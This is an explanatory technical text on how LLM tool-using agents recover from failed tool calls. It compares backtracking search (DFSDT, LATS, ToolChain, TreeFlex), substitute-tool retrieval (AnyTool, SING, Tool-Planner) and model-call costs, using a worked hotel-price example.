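Breadth-first search, the main alternative, tries every option at one level before going deeper. If each node has three possible calls and the solution takes four, breadth-first search makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 calls before it reaches the fourth level, while depth-first search needs only four calls if its first choice at each level is right. Qin and colleagues wanted just one valid solution per task, so they didn't need the many partial paths that breadth-first search produces.

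Qin and colleagues also dropped a step from classical depth-first search, which generates several candidates at each node, ranks them, and follows the best one. A language model that ranks n candidates by comparing them in pairs needs about n log n comparisons, or roughly 24 for eight candidates, and each comparison is a model call. They noticed that the top-ranked candidate was usually the one the model had generated first. DFSDT therefore follows each call as soon as the model proposes it, and asks for an alternative only after that branch has failed. They say this version explores almost the same nodes as the classical one, but they give no figures.

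### The hotel task as a tree

In the hotel task, a good search looks like this:

```
Task
└── Hotel search: one hotel
    └── Price lookup: 24,000 yen
        ├── Converter A: error 503
        │   └── Finish by Giving Up
        └── Converter B: 150 euros
            └── Send email: sent
                └── Finish with Final Answer
```

The agent makes five tool calls, the same number as a ReAct agent that switches to B immediately. It also makes one extra model call to give up on A. Unlike a Reflexion agent, it doesn't repeat the hotel search or the price lookup.

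Backtracking helps very little here, because a ReAct agent can call B without going back. It is more useful when the bad choice came before the failed call, such as choosing a hotel whose price no tool can look up. A DFSDT agent can give up on that hotel and search for another, while nothing prompts a ReAct agent to reconsider it.

DFSDT suits permanent faults better than transient ones. After the 503 error, the agent can still retry A on the same branch, as it could with ReAct. But once it has gone back, DFSDT prompts it to make a different call, which steers it away from A even if A has recovered.

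Depth-first search doesn't catch converter C's error either. If the agent chooses C after A fails, it emails the wrong price and gives its final answer, so the search ends without trying B.

### The 2023 experiments

Qin and colleagues first compared DFSDT with ReAct using ChatGPT. DFSDT makes more model calls, so they added a third method that repeats ReAct from the start until it has cost as much as DFSDT. A task counted as passed if any of these attempts found a valid solution. The pass rates, in percent, were:

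| Method | I1 | I2 | I3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 37.8 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| ReAct repeated at equal cost | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
| DFSDT | 58.0 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

#### What the equal-cost comparison establishes

Any method that gets more attempts will probably solve more tasks, so comparing DFSDT with a single ReAct run would exaggerate the value of searching. The repeated ReAct runs show that extra attempts account for an average of 9.2 of the 28.5 points that DFSDT gained. The other 19.3 come from how DFSDT uses its budget. Extra attempts explain more than half of the gain on the single-tool tasks of I1, but only 7.0 of the 35.2 points on I3.

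This is good evidence that going back works better than starting afresh when the new attempt has no memory of the old one. A fresh attempt has to get all the early steps right again and may make the same mistake at the same point. DFSDT keeps the steps that worked and asks the model for a different next step. The experiment changes both things at once, so we can't tell which matters more. Qin and colleagues describe DFSDT as a more general form of Reflexion, but they didn't test Reflexion, which would have given each new attempt a memory of the earlier ones.

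ToolLLM also concludes that DFSDT can solve tasks that ReAct can't solve no matter how many times it runs. That goes too far, since the experiment repeated ReAct only until its total cost matched DFSDT's.

#### Results with other models

The main test covered more models but had no equal-cost baseline. These are the average pass rates in percent:

| Model | ReAct | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 |
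| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5 | 43.1 |
| Claude 2 | 6.8 | 22.6 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 |

ChatGPT with DFSDT passed more tasks than GPT-4 with ReAct. Among the models that passed any tasks, ToolLLaMA, the 7-billion-parameter model that Qin and colleagues trained on their DFSDT solutions, gained the most from searching. GPT-4 gained the least, perhaps because it had fewer mistakes to undo. But searching can't replace basic skill with tools, since two other open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, passed no tasks with either method.

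The size of these gains is uncertain because the judging rules can credit an agent that gives up after trying every API, and an agent using depth-first search is more likely to try them all.

### What backtracking can't undo

When an agent backtracks, the program restores the conversation but not the outside world. Suppose the agent emails C's price, then notices the mistake, gives up and returns to the point before the conversion. The colleague still has the email, though it is no longer in the agent's context.

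Backtracking can be worse than ReAct in this situation. A ReAct agent's context includes the email it already sent, so it can write the next one as a correction. A DFSDT agent is shown only the calls it has already made from the node it returned to. Those include converter C but not the email, which came later on the abandoned branch, so the agent may send the new price as if it were the first message.

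Qin and colleagues tell the model in their prompt that state changes are irreversible and that it can't return to a previous state. This is odd for a method built on going back, but it is correct about the outside world, where going back doesn't undo what a tool call changed. The example tasks in their paper only involve looking up information or generating text, so this problem would rarely have come up.

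#### Four kinds of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish an agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which it can restore only in part. They sort actions into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What going back requires |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file, querying a database | Nothing, because the action changed nothing |
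| Reversible | Creating a file | An exact undo, such as deleting the file |
| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | A partial repair, such as a correction or a cancellation with a fee |
| Irreversible | A settled payment, deleting data that has no backup | No acceptable repair exists |

(Programmers usually use "idempotent" more broadly, for any action that has the same effect however often it runs.)

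Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model or planner can't remove these limits, because they come from the actions. Developers' only options are to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel an action, or to delay steps that are hard to undo.

Their method is designed for cases where a user changes the instructions partway through a task, but it also applies to a failed branch. The program finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly undone, goes back to just before it, and undoes or compensates for what came after. In tests with simulated tools and DeepSeek-V3, this worked about as well as restarting the whole task and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

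They also propose a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or can be exactly undone. A high ratio doesn't mean a task is safe, because the ratio doesn't measure when the agent uses each tool. The hotel task's ratio is five out of six, but a single email sent too early is enough to spoil the task.

#### A search that treats some actions as final

Other search methods have this problem too. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that the common ones all assume an agent can return to an earlier state. It lists sending an email, making a financial trade and administering a medication as actions that break this assumption, and calls for new methods that can handle them.

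The survey treats web navigation as fully reversible, which is too optimistic. A web agent can submit a form, delete an item or log out. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, built a search for web agents that takes such actions into account. It calls an action destructive if it changes lasting data, and looks for signs of this twice:

- Before an action, the program treats most button clicks and presses of the Enter key as potentially destructive. It makes exceptions for buttons with labels such as "back" or "search".
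- After the action, it checks what the browser sent. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server.

The search explores safe actions first and puts off destructive ones. After taking a destructive action, it marks all earlier states as invalid and makes the current state the new root of the tree. The agent can then backtrack only as far as that root.

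Even safe backtracking can fail on the web, because a page may have changed since the agent's last visit. WebOperator therefore repeats the earlier steps in a second browser tab and compares each page with a stored snapshot. If a page doesn't match, WebOperator abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. That score reflects the whole system, including better ways of generating candidate actions, so it doesn't show how much the safety rules contributed.

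Developers could use similar rules for API calls, since ToolBench records the request type of every API. The rules would make some mistakes. For instance, if a currency converter accepted only POST requests, the program would treat a harmless conversion as final.

#### Tasks that allow safe search

Search is safest when every call only fetches or calculates something. Extra calls then take time and money, and may use up a rate limit, but they leave nothing to clean up. Search is also safe when the program can save and restore everything the agent changes, as with a code repository or a test database.

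Many other tasks become safe if the irreversible step comes last. In the hotel task, a developer could withhold the email tool until the agent has settled on a price. The agent could then compare the converters' answers before sending the email. Ordinary DFSDT stops at the first answer, so the developer would have to ask for more than one to make this comparison possible.

### Other ways to choose where to search

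DFSDT always continues from the most recent node that the agent hasn't abandoned. Other methods compare nodes across the whole tree and continue from whichever looks best.

#### ToolChain and A* search

Zhuang and colleagues based ToolChain on A* search, a classical algorithm for finding the cheapest path to a goal. At each step, it expands the node n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

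where g(n) is the cost of the path so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. A plan of tool calls has no obvious cost, so they built one from two sources, previous successful plans and the model's own preferences. With the default settings, each call adds this amount to g:

step cost = √((1 − m) × (1 − s))

Here m measures how closely the plan so far matches a stored successful plan, and s is the share of answers that propose this call when the program prompts the model ten times for the next one. The search therefore favors calls that resemble what worked before and that the model keeps suggesting. For h, the program checks how late the call usually comes in stored plans. It also has the model generate the rest of the plan and estimates how much of the whole plan is already complete.

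Neither part of the cost depends directly on what a tool returns. If the model suggests converter A most often, A gets a low cost even while its service is down. Zhuang and colleagues define the task as finding a complete plan and then executing it. This avoids side effects during the search, but it also means that the search can't detect an outage.

They tested ToolChain on four sets of tasks from Xu and colleagues' ToolBench dataset: searching for homes, booking trips, editing Google Sheets and doing simulated household chores. This dataset is separate from the RapidAPI collection of the same name that Qin and colleagues built. The scores below are average success rates in percent and can't be compared with Qin and colleagues' pass rates. Tree of Thoughts is an earlier search method in which the model proposes several next steps and rates them.

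| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 59.3 | 69.6 |
| AdaPlanner | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 59.5 | 69.9 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 59.9 | 69.3 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 64.8 | 72.1 |
| ToolChain | 68.5 | 74.7 |

Depth-first search was barely better than ReAct here. This suggests that the large gain Qin and colleagues found may not carry over to other tools, though it doesn't contradict their results, because both the tasks and the form of the search were different.

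Error messages may explain part of the difference. In the home search and trip booking tasks, error messages show the exact mistake, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, so an agent can fix it without exploring alternatives. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, AdaPlanner solved 90% of the home search tasks, while depth-first search solved 82%. Zhuang and colleagues found that tree search generally did better on the other two sets, which have many more functions to choose from.

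With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ToolChain also ran 37.2% faster than breadth-first Tree of Thoughts and 415.84% faster than Monte Carlo tree search. The second figure presumably means ToolChain took about a fifth as long as Monte Carlo tree search, which has the model play out each plan to the end before judging it. ToolChain extends a plan one step at a time.

#### LATS and Monte Carlo tree search

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search to agents that act as they search. Their method, LATS, repeats six operations:

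1. Selection: starting at the root, choose a promising branch at each level until reaching the end of the explored tree.
2. Expansion: have the model propose several actions, usually five, and carry them out.
3. Evaluation: score each new node using the model's own rating and how often the model proposed that action.
4. Simulation: continue from the best node until the attempt ends.
5. Backpropagation: use the outcome to update the value of every node on the path.
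6. Reflection: if the attempt failed, write a lesson for later attempts, as in Reflexion.

Selection uses a formula that balances promising nodes against neglected ones:

UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the current value of node s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N(p) is the same count for its parent. The second term shrinks with repeated visits to a node, so the search eventually tries other nodes. A larger w increases exploration.

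With GPT-3.5, LATS answered 63% of a set of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 32% for ReAct and 51% for Reflexion. Zhou and colleagues also tried 250 ReAct attempts per question, to match the number of samples LATS could use. This reached only 42%, which agrees with Qin and colleagues' finding that repeated attempts alone help much less than search. When Zhou and colleagues replaced LATS's Monte Carlo tree search with a depth-first version that drops low-rated branches, its score fell to 42%. However, as in the original Reflexion tests, all the agents received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

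LATS also did better than ReAct and Reflexion on WebShop, the simulated shop where Reflexion had failed to improve on ReAct. LATS bought a product that met every requirement in 38% of tasks, compared with 35% for Reflexion and 28% for ReAct. It could make up to 30 attempts per task, and each could end in a purchase, so in a real shop the user might have had to pay for and then return the products bought in earlier attempts.

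Zhou and colleagues argue that language models can easily return to an earlier step "by simply copy-pasting historical text input". This restores the model's context, but it doesn't undo an action such as a purchase. They acknowledge as a limitation that some environments won't let an agent return to an earlier state.

#### Long tasks with many tools

LATS did much worse on longer tasks. In *ML-Tool-Bench*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) gave agents 61 data-analysis tools and 15 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. A solution can take 20 or more tool calls, from loading the data to submitting predictions. The researchers ran each method ten times per competition and compared the results with Kaggle's public rankings.

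They also tested three simpler versions of Monte Carlo tree search that replace the model's ratings with automatic checks. One rewards only a trained model or a valid submission. Another rewards each completed stage, for example when no missing values remain in the data. The third, hierarchical version searches one stage at a time and offers only the tools for that stage.

The table shows medians across the competitions, and a higher percentile is better. The costs are totals for 50 runs with GPT-4.1-mini on five of the competitions.

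| Method | GPT-4o: valid runs | GPT-4o: percentile | GPT-4.1-mini: valid runs | GPT-4.1-mini: percentile | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 60% | 0.58 | 30% | 0 | $7.08 |
| LATS | 60% | 7.17 | 20% | 0 | $75.02 |
| Reward for the outcome | 60% | 7.12 | 10% | 0 | $12.86 |
| Reward for each stage | 80% | 9.36 | 70% | 14.43 | $18.59 |
| Hierarchical | 70% | 17.10 | 80% | 16.32 | $22.42 |

With GPT-4.1-mini, LATS cost over ten times as much as ReAct and produced no better results. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the model's ratings, which became inconsistent as trajectories grew longer, so the search sometimes chose failed branches over successful ones. DFSDT also depends on telling failed branches from successful ones, and the agent makes that judgement itself whenever it decides whether to give up.

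The percentiles are rough because some methods scored 0 on one competition and 100 on another. The better methods needed a person to define the stages in advance, which is practical for a standard data-analysis job but not for an arbitrary request. A ReAct agent that wrote its own code instead of calling the tools did better than every search method.

ML-Tool-Bench also makes changes easy to undo. Each node stores the tables and models that its own tool call produced, and the agent can use only the objects stored along its current path. A bad call on one branch therefore can't damage the data on another, and going back restores the data as well as the conversation.

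#### TreeFlex: the agent chooses the node

All the methods so far follow a fixed rule for where to search next. In TreeFlex, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, the agent makes that choice. One model alternates between two roles:

- In the Reflection role, it sees the task and a short summary of every saved node. It picks a node to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there.
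- In the Execution role, it sees only the path to that node. It carries out the instruction with the usual tools, then either saves its progress as a new node or proposes a solution.

The Reflection role then accepts the solution or picks another node. The program saves and restores the agent's working environment along with its context, so in a programming task, going back also restores the code.

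Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work this way and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require evidence from several documents. They also trained the same model with ReAct and with FoldAgent, a method that hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only a report of each. TreeFlex answered 48.8% of questions correctly, against 41.5% for ReAct and 42.8% for FoldAgent. On the 67 hardest questions, TreeFlex scored 13.4% and ReAct 3.9%.

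TreeFlex also made far more retrieval calls than ReAct, 30.4 per attempt compared with 5.4. Here too, repeating ReAct did not close the accuracy gap. A majority vote over five ReAct attempts used 27.0 retrieval calls and got 44.0% right.

The method also did well at fixing software bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, a trained 9-billion-parameter model resolved 54.9% with TreeFlex and 43.3% with FoldAgent. Part of that lead came from FoldAgent's prompt. Before training, a better prompt raised FoldAgent to 49.5%, close to TreeFlex's 51.1% at the same stage.

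It is less clear that going back caused these gains. On the programming tasks, the untrained TreeFlex agent returned to an earlier node in 43.0% of its attempts. After training, it did so in only 12.2%, yet it resolved more issues. On the research questions, different training settings produced very different amounts of branching but similar accuracy. TreeFlex also keeps abandoned work out of the agent's context, which may have helped as much as backtracking did. Any such benefit would have to come from the context being cleaner, since giving ReAct almost eight times as much room for context raised its score on the research questions by only 1.2 points.

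## Finding a substitute for the failed tool

All four strategies can switch only to tools that the agent knows about. If converter A is the only converter on the agent's list, ReAct has nothing to switch to, AdaPlanner can't write another converter into its plan, and depth-first search runs out of branches. A substitute can come from three places:

- the tools already in the agent's prompt
- a new search of a larger tool library
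- groups of equivalent tools, prepared before the task

### Tools already in the prompt

A substitute takes the least work to find when the agent already has its definition, because the agent only has to recognise that the tool does the same job. For the broken-tool test in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun and colleagues had a language model write each substitute with a completely different name and slightly different parameters. For example, "search_accommodation" might replace "find_hotels". The best models still chose the substitute in over three-quarters of cases. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested on ToolMaze also did best when a simple substitute was available.

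A developer can instead set the order of substitutes in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a program that tries a main search API, then a backup, then cached results, and finally tells the model that search is unavailable. The program needs no model calls to choose the next tool, but it covers only the failures the developer expected.

A prompt can hold only a limited number of tool definitions. In *AnyTool*, Du, Wei and Zhang (2024) found that the definitions of the more than 16,000 APIs in ToolBench did not fit into GPT-4's largest context at the time, 128,000 tokens. Some current models accept far more text, but long tool lists still use many tokens. In *SING*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) needed 693,574 tokens for the definitions of 7,471 tools.

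### Searching the tool library

An agent with a short tool list can search a library for more tools. Qin and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, as a retriever for ToolBench. The retriever converts the task and each API's documentation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then ranks the APIs by how close their embeddings are to the task's.

Qin and colleagues then gave ToolLLaMA the retriever's top five APIs instead of the ones supplied with each task. With DFSDT, its average pass rate was 67.3%, compared with 66.7% for the supplied APIs. They explain that many supplied APIs had similar alternatives that worked better. This is plausible for a marketplace with many overlapping services, but the effect varied widely between task sets. The pass rate rose from 57.0% to 64.0% on one set of I1 tasks, fell from 77.0% to 68.5% on one set of I2 tasks,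 and barely changed on I3.

The scoring may also have favoured the retriever. A task counted as a pass if the judge decided it was impossible with the APIs the agent had. When Du and colleagues gave agents randomly chosen APIs, the pass rate under this rule was 99.0%. When they removed the tasks that no API in the library could solve and counted only solved tasks as passes, ToolLLaMA scored 22.9% with the retriever and 25.6% with the supplied APIs, so the retriever's small advantage depends on the scoring rule.

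In any case, this retriever runs once, before the first tool call, so it can't respond to a failure.

#### AnyTool's search and self-reflection

AnyTool can search again after a failure. Its retriever follows RapidAPI's own hierarchy, with GPT-4 in every role:

1. A meta-agent reads the task, chooses relevant categories, such as finance, and creates an agent for each.
2. Each category agent chooses promising tools from its category and assigns them to tool agents.
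3. Each tool agent looks through the APIs in its tools and adds useful ones to a shared pool, which holds up to 64.
4. A solver attempts the task with the APIs in the pool, usually with DFSDT.

If the solver gives up, it has to explain why and name any APIs that were irrelevant or did not work. If it gives an answer, GPT-4 checks it and explains any rejection. The program adds either explanation to the search agents' histories and reactivates the agents from the bottom up, first the tool agents, then the category agents and finally the meta-agent. The search therefore starts close to the failed API and widens only if necessary.

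After the solver gives up, the program also removes the APIs the solver named from the pool and deletes their calls from the solver's history. The solver therefore can't call converter A again, even if A's fault was temporary.

Du and colleagues tested AnyTool with parts removed. These are the percentages of tasks solved on one set of I2 tasks and on I3:

| Version | I2 | I3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AnyTool | 58.9 | 63.2 |
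| One search agent instead of a hierarchy | 22.4 | 15.8 |
| No self-reflection | 19.6 | 15.8 |
| Self-reflection reactivates only the tool agents | 43.9 | 44.7 |
| Solver without backtracking | 50.5 | 60.3 |
| Library cut to 10,000 random APIs | 38.1 | 36.8 |
| Library cut to 1,000 random APIs | 18.6 | 7.9 |

Of AnyTool's own parts, self-reflection and the hierarchy mattered most, but these figures probably overstate the value of self-reflection. GPT-4 decided both whether AnyTool should try again and whether its final answers were correct, so AnyTool could retry until an answer passed a check very similar to the final grading. The I3 set also had only 38 tasks after filtering, so each task changes the score by 2.6 percentage points.

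The results with smaller libraries show that access to more APIs helps, but not how much of that help comes from substitutes, because randomly shrinking a library can also remove the only API that does a particular job.

#### Searching in the middle of a task

In Shi and colleagues' system, SING, the agent starts with no tools. At each step it can search for tools, call one it has found, or answer the user, so it can look for a substitute as soon as a call fails. The library contains 779 Model Context Protocol servers. A language model labelled each tool in advance with the goals it serves, such as converting city names to coordinates. The search matches the agent's current need to both these goals and the tools' descriptions.

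In one run, the user asked for the distance between two national parks in Alaska. The search returned five servers. The Google Maps server was unavailable, so the agent switched to OpenStreetMap, got the coordinates and calculated 1,279 km. The reference answer was 1,283.5 km, and the judge accepted the result.

Shi and colleagues compared agents that searched the whole library with agents that received the right servers from the start, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro for both. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real servers, the agents that searched completed 45.1% of tasks, against 40.3% for the others. Shi and colleagues suggest that searching gave the agents a shorter and more relevant list of tools. On MCP-Atlas, the agents that searched did much worse, with 40.2% against 65.2%. MCP-Atlas tasks usually need two to four servers, and the search's top five results included all of them in only 5.4%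 of cases.

A language model attributed 91 of the 299 MCP-Atlas task failures with SING mainly to the search. In one, the agent needed data from a particular type of database. It reworded its request more than fifteen times, but the search kept returning tools for a different database or for fetching web pages. A better recovery strategy wouldn't have helped, because the agent never found a tool that could reach the data.

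### Preparing groups of equivalent tools: Tool-Planner

Tool-Planner (Liu et al., ICLR 2025) does much of the search for substitutes before any task begins. It sorts the library into toolkits, groups of tools with the same or similar function. RapidAPI's own categories are too broad for this, since a finance category might contain both currency converters and share-price tools.

#### Building the toolkits

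A language model reads each API's documentation and writes a short explanation of what the API does. A model called SimCSE turns each explanation into an embedding. An algorithm called k-means++ then divides the embeddings into k groups, T_1 to T_k, so as to minimise

Σ_{i=1}^{k} Σ_{e ∈ T_i} ‖e − μ_i‖²

where e is a tool's embedding and μ_i is the average of all the embeddings in group i. In other words, it tries to keep every tool close to the centre of its group. The algorithm picks k starting centres that are well spread out, assigns each tool to the nearest one, recalculates the centres, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. For ToolBench, Liu and colleagues set k to 1,800, which gives about nine APIs per toolkit.

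Finally, the language model writes one description for each toolkit.

#### Planning and switching

The agent plans with the toolkit descriptions and reads the documentation of individual tools only when it reaches the relevant step. In simplified pseudocode:

```
plan = model(task, toolkit descriptions)
step = 1
while step <= length of plan:
    for tool in the toolkit for this step:
        parameters = model(results so far, tool's documentation)
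        result = run(tool, parameters)
        if result is not an error message:
            save result
            step = step + 1
            go to the next step of the plan
    # every tool in the toolkit has failed
    new_plan = model(task, results so far, plan, errors)
    step = point where new_plan branches off from plan
    plan = new_plan
```

When a call fails, the agent tries another tool from the same toolkit without changing the plan. It revises the plan only when every tool in the toolkit has failed, and it keeps the results from steps that the old and new plans share. This replanning works like DFSDT, except that each node in the tree is a toolkit instead of a single call.

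In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent needs to check the status of a login system. It tries StatusPage and then Pingdom, which both return errors, and then gets an answer from UptimeRobot, all without changing its plan.

#### The hotel task with Tool-Planner

For the hotel task, the plan would have four toolkits: hotel search, price lookup, currency conversion and email. Suppose the conversion toolkit contains A, B and C. As prompted, the agent picks a tool at random, so it starts with A a third of the time. When it does, it gets the 503 error, moves on to B or C without retrying A, and finishes the task in five tool calls. If it starts with B or C, it needs only four.

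Grouping the converters doesn't expose C's error, because the program checks only for error messages. The agent still has an even chance of emailing the wrong price.

If an email service sends the message but its reply times out, Tool-Planner treats the call as failed and tries another service in the email toolkit, so the colleague gets two emails. An idempotency key would not prevent this, because the second service has no record of the first one's requests. The program should therefore check the sent messages before switching, as it should before a retry.

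#### Adding toolkits to the other strategies

Liu and colleagues gave toolkits to ReAct and AdaPlanner and compared the results with GPT-4. Tool-Planner is depth-first search with toolkits. The table shows pass rates in percent, without and with toolkits, on four of ToolBench's six test sets.

| Strategy | I1, Tool set | I2, Instruction set | I2, Category set | I3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.5 → 55.5 | 64.5 → 72.5 | 67.5 → 68.0 | 42.0 → 59.0 |
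| AdaPlanner | 60.5 → 72.5 | 75.5 → 78.5 | 68.0 → 70.0 | 70.0 → 73.0 |
| Depth-first search | 72.0 → 78.5 | 77.5 → 83.5 | 69.5 → 77.5 | 71.0 → 83.0 |

Every score improved, by amounts ranging from half a point for ReAct on the second I2 set to 17 points for ReAct on I3. AdaPlanner with toolkits did about as well on average as depth-first search without them.

Search helped roughly twice as much as having substitutes, judging by the table's pass rates. Averaged over the four sets, adding toolkits to ReAct raised its pass rate by 8.6 points, replacing ReAct with depth-first search raised it by 17.4, and doing both raised it by 25.5. The combined gain is almost the sum of the two, so they seem to have fixed mostly different failures. The gains overlapped slightly more on I3, where toolkits added 17 points, search added 29 and both together added 41.

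Some of the 8.6 points may not come from substituting tools. With toolkits, the model also plans from short descriptions instead of detailed documentation, which could improve its plans even when no tool fails. Liu and colleagues did not test the two effects separately or add faults deliberately.

AnyTool's results point the other way. Removing backtracking from its solver lowered its score by 8.4 points on I2 and 2.9 on I3, while removing self-reflection lowered it by 39.3 and 47.4. But the two systems started from different positions, since AnyTool had to find its own tools and its first search often missed something. It could also start a new attempt after a failure, which left less for backtracking to fix. Substitutes probably matter most when the agent's list lacks a working tool for some step, and backtracking when the agent has the right tools but made a bad choice earlier.

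#### How large a toolkit should be

On the I1 Instruction set, Tool-Planner did best with an average of about nine tools per toolkit. With smaller toolkits, the agent runs out of substitutes sooner and has to replan more often. Larger toolkits start to mix tools with different functions, so the agent may switch to a tool that can't do the job. The best size depends on the tool library, since a library with few overlapping services has few equivalent tools to group.

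The k-means++ method also needs the number of groups in advance. Liu and colleagues tried DBSCAN instead, which groups tools whose embeddings are within a chosen distance of each other. At a distance of 0.02, it did about as well as k-means++. When the distance was raised to 0.16, its win rate on the I2 Instruction set fell from 70.3% to 45.5%, so grouping tools that aren't equivalent can evidently do more harm than missing some that are.

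The quality of the embeddings mattered too. Replacing SimCSE with RoBERTa-base, a general-purpose text model, lowered the pass rate on I3 from 83.0% to 73.0%.

Liu and colleagues attribute 13.5% of Tool-Planner's errors to incomplete clusters, in which the toolkit lacked an API that could have solved the problem. For example, if the algorithm had placed converter B in a toolkit for share prices, the agent would not find it when converter A failed. None of their error categories covers a substitute that returns a wrong answer without an error message, so the 13.5% includes only errors caused by equivalents that the clustering missed.

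#### Using the substitute correctly

With a toolkit, the agent knows which tool to try next, but it still has to read the new tool's documentation and fill in its parameters. Liu and colleagues' test with Llama-2-13B, a small model from 2023, suggests that this is the harder part. When Llama planned and GPT-4 carried out the plan, the average pass rate was 73.1%, close to the 77.3% when GPT-4 did both. With the roles reversed, the pass rate was 10.8%.

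#### A hand-built alternative

A developer with only a few tools can specify the substitutes by hand. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) represents tools as points in a graph and gives each connection a weight, with higher weights for backups than for preferred tools. A standard algorithm finds the route to the goal with the lowest total weight. If a tool fails, the program sets the weights of its connections to infinity and recalculates the route. It calls the language model only if no route remains or a monitor flags a risk, such as an unusually large refund.

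The method gave an acceptable outcome in all 19 test scenarios, but the tools and the model were simulated, and no tool returned wrong data. Bholani also proposes raising a tool's cost when its error rate rises, which would steer an agent away from A but not from C.

### How a substitute can go wrong

A substitute can work as its documentation describes and still give the agent something different from what the original would have returned.

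**Different units.** Suppose the hotel price tool fails and its substitute returns the price in US dollars. If the agent passes 150 dollars to the converter as 150 yen, it gets 0.94 euros, which is obviously wrong. It would be much harder to notice that a price excludes tax or covers two nights. Even tools with nearly identical descriptions can use different units, so the agent should check the new tool's units and definitions before using its result in a later step.

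Even correct substitutes can give slightly different results. The 4.5 km gap in the Alaskan example probably arose because the two sources list slightly different coordinates for each park. A gap this small is harmless in most tasks, but a program that rejects any difference between two tools' results would treat it as a fault.

Cached results are a convenient last resort, but they may be out of date. If the program falls back to a stored rate of 150 yen to the euro, the hotel's price comes out as 160 euros instead of 150, and no error appears. The program should label the result as cached and give its age. The agent can then decide whether an old value is good enough, as it may be for a city's coordinates but not for tonight's hotel price.

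**Missing permissions.** A substitute may need an account or key that the agent doesn't have. In such cases, *EDGE* (2026), which traces and repairs errors in multi-agent systems, requires the agent to ask for credentials or switch to a permitted public alternative, and never to pretend that the login succeeded.

The studies of tool search largely avoid this problem. A single RapidAPI key lets an agent connect to many of ToolBench's APIs. Shi and colleagues excluded servers that needed a private workspace or a user's own credentials, and set up access to some essential servers themselves. Agents outside these tests will probably find more substitutes they can't use.

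Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Detour Is the Danger* that a replacement route can complete the task but leave out a check that the original route included.

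## Counting the model calls

Every recovery costs extra model calls, and the four strategies spend them differently. Suppose a task needs n tool calls when nothing goes wrong, and the tool at step f fails. The counts below rest on four assumptions:

- The agent makes one tool call per model call, plus a last model call to write its answer.
- It calls the failing tool k times (so k is 1 if it never retries), and the next tool it tries works.
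- It makes no other mistakes.
- Every model call counts the same, however long it is.

A ReAct run without a fault takes n tool calls and n + 1 model calls. This count assumes that each model call requests at most one tool call, which is a simplification. One model call can request several, as in *RelAgent* (2026), where agents act as data scientists. In the hotel task, an agent could call converters B and C together and compare their results without an extra model call.

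### A formula for each strategy

With ReAct, each failed call adds one model call:

n + k + 1

The number of model calls does not depend on where in the task the failure happens. If the program retries automatically, the model receives only the last error, and the total is n + 2 regardless of the number of retries.

Reflexion pays for the first attempt, the lesson and a complete second attempt. The first attempt takes f − 1 successful calls, k failed ones and one to end the attempt. Let e be 1 if a language model evaluates each attempt and 0 if a simple rule does. With one restart, the total is:

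(f + k) + 1 + (n + 1) + 2e = n + f + k + 2 + 2e

Late failures therefore take the most model calls to recover from. If the last step of a 20-step task fails once, ReAct needs 22 model calls and Reflexion needs at least 43. Each further attempt that fails in the same way adds f + k + 1 + e calls.

AdaPlanner makes one call to write the plan and one to check its syntax. Each revision takes two more, one for the new plan and one to set start_from. If each failed call leads to a revision, and q is the number of ask_LLM() calls that run, the total is:

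2 + 2k + q

This assumes that the program doesn't check the syntax of the revised plan, since each check would add a call. Task length affects the count only through q. The 20-step task with one failure takes four model calls if code can read every result directly, but 25 if every step needs ask_LLM(), which is more than ReAct takes.

With DFSDT, the agent makes a model call to give up on each failed call:

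n + 2k + 1

If an agent goes back one node at a time, changing an earlier decision takes two more model calls for every extra step back, one to give up on the node and one to redo the step. For example, an agent that finds no price for its hotel and has to choose another needs nine model calls in all.

### The hotel task in numbers

Here n is 4 and f is 3. Each agent tries converter A first and converter B next.

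| Strategy | Model calls without a fault | Model calls when A fails | Tool calls when A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, switching at once | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| ReAct, one retry by the agent | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| ReAct, two automatic retries | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Reflexion, rule as evaluator | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Reflexion, model as evaluator | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| AdaPlanner, plan as shown earlier | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| AdaPlanner, no ask_LLM() calls | 2 | 4 | 5 |
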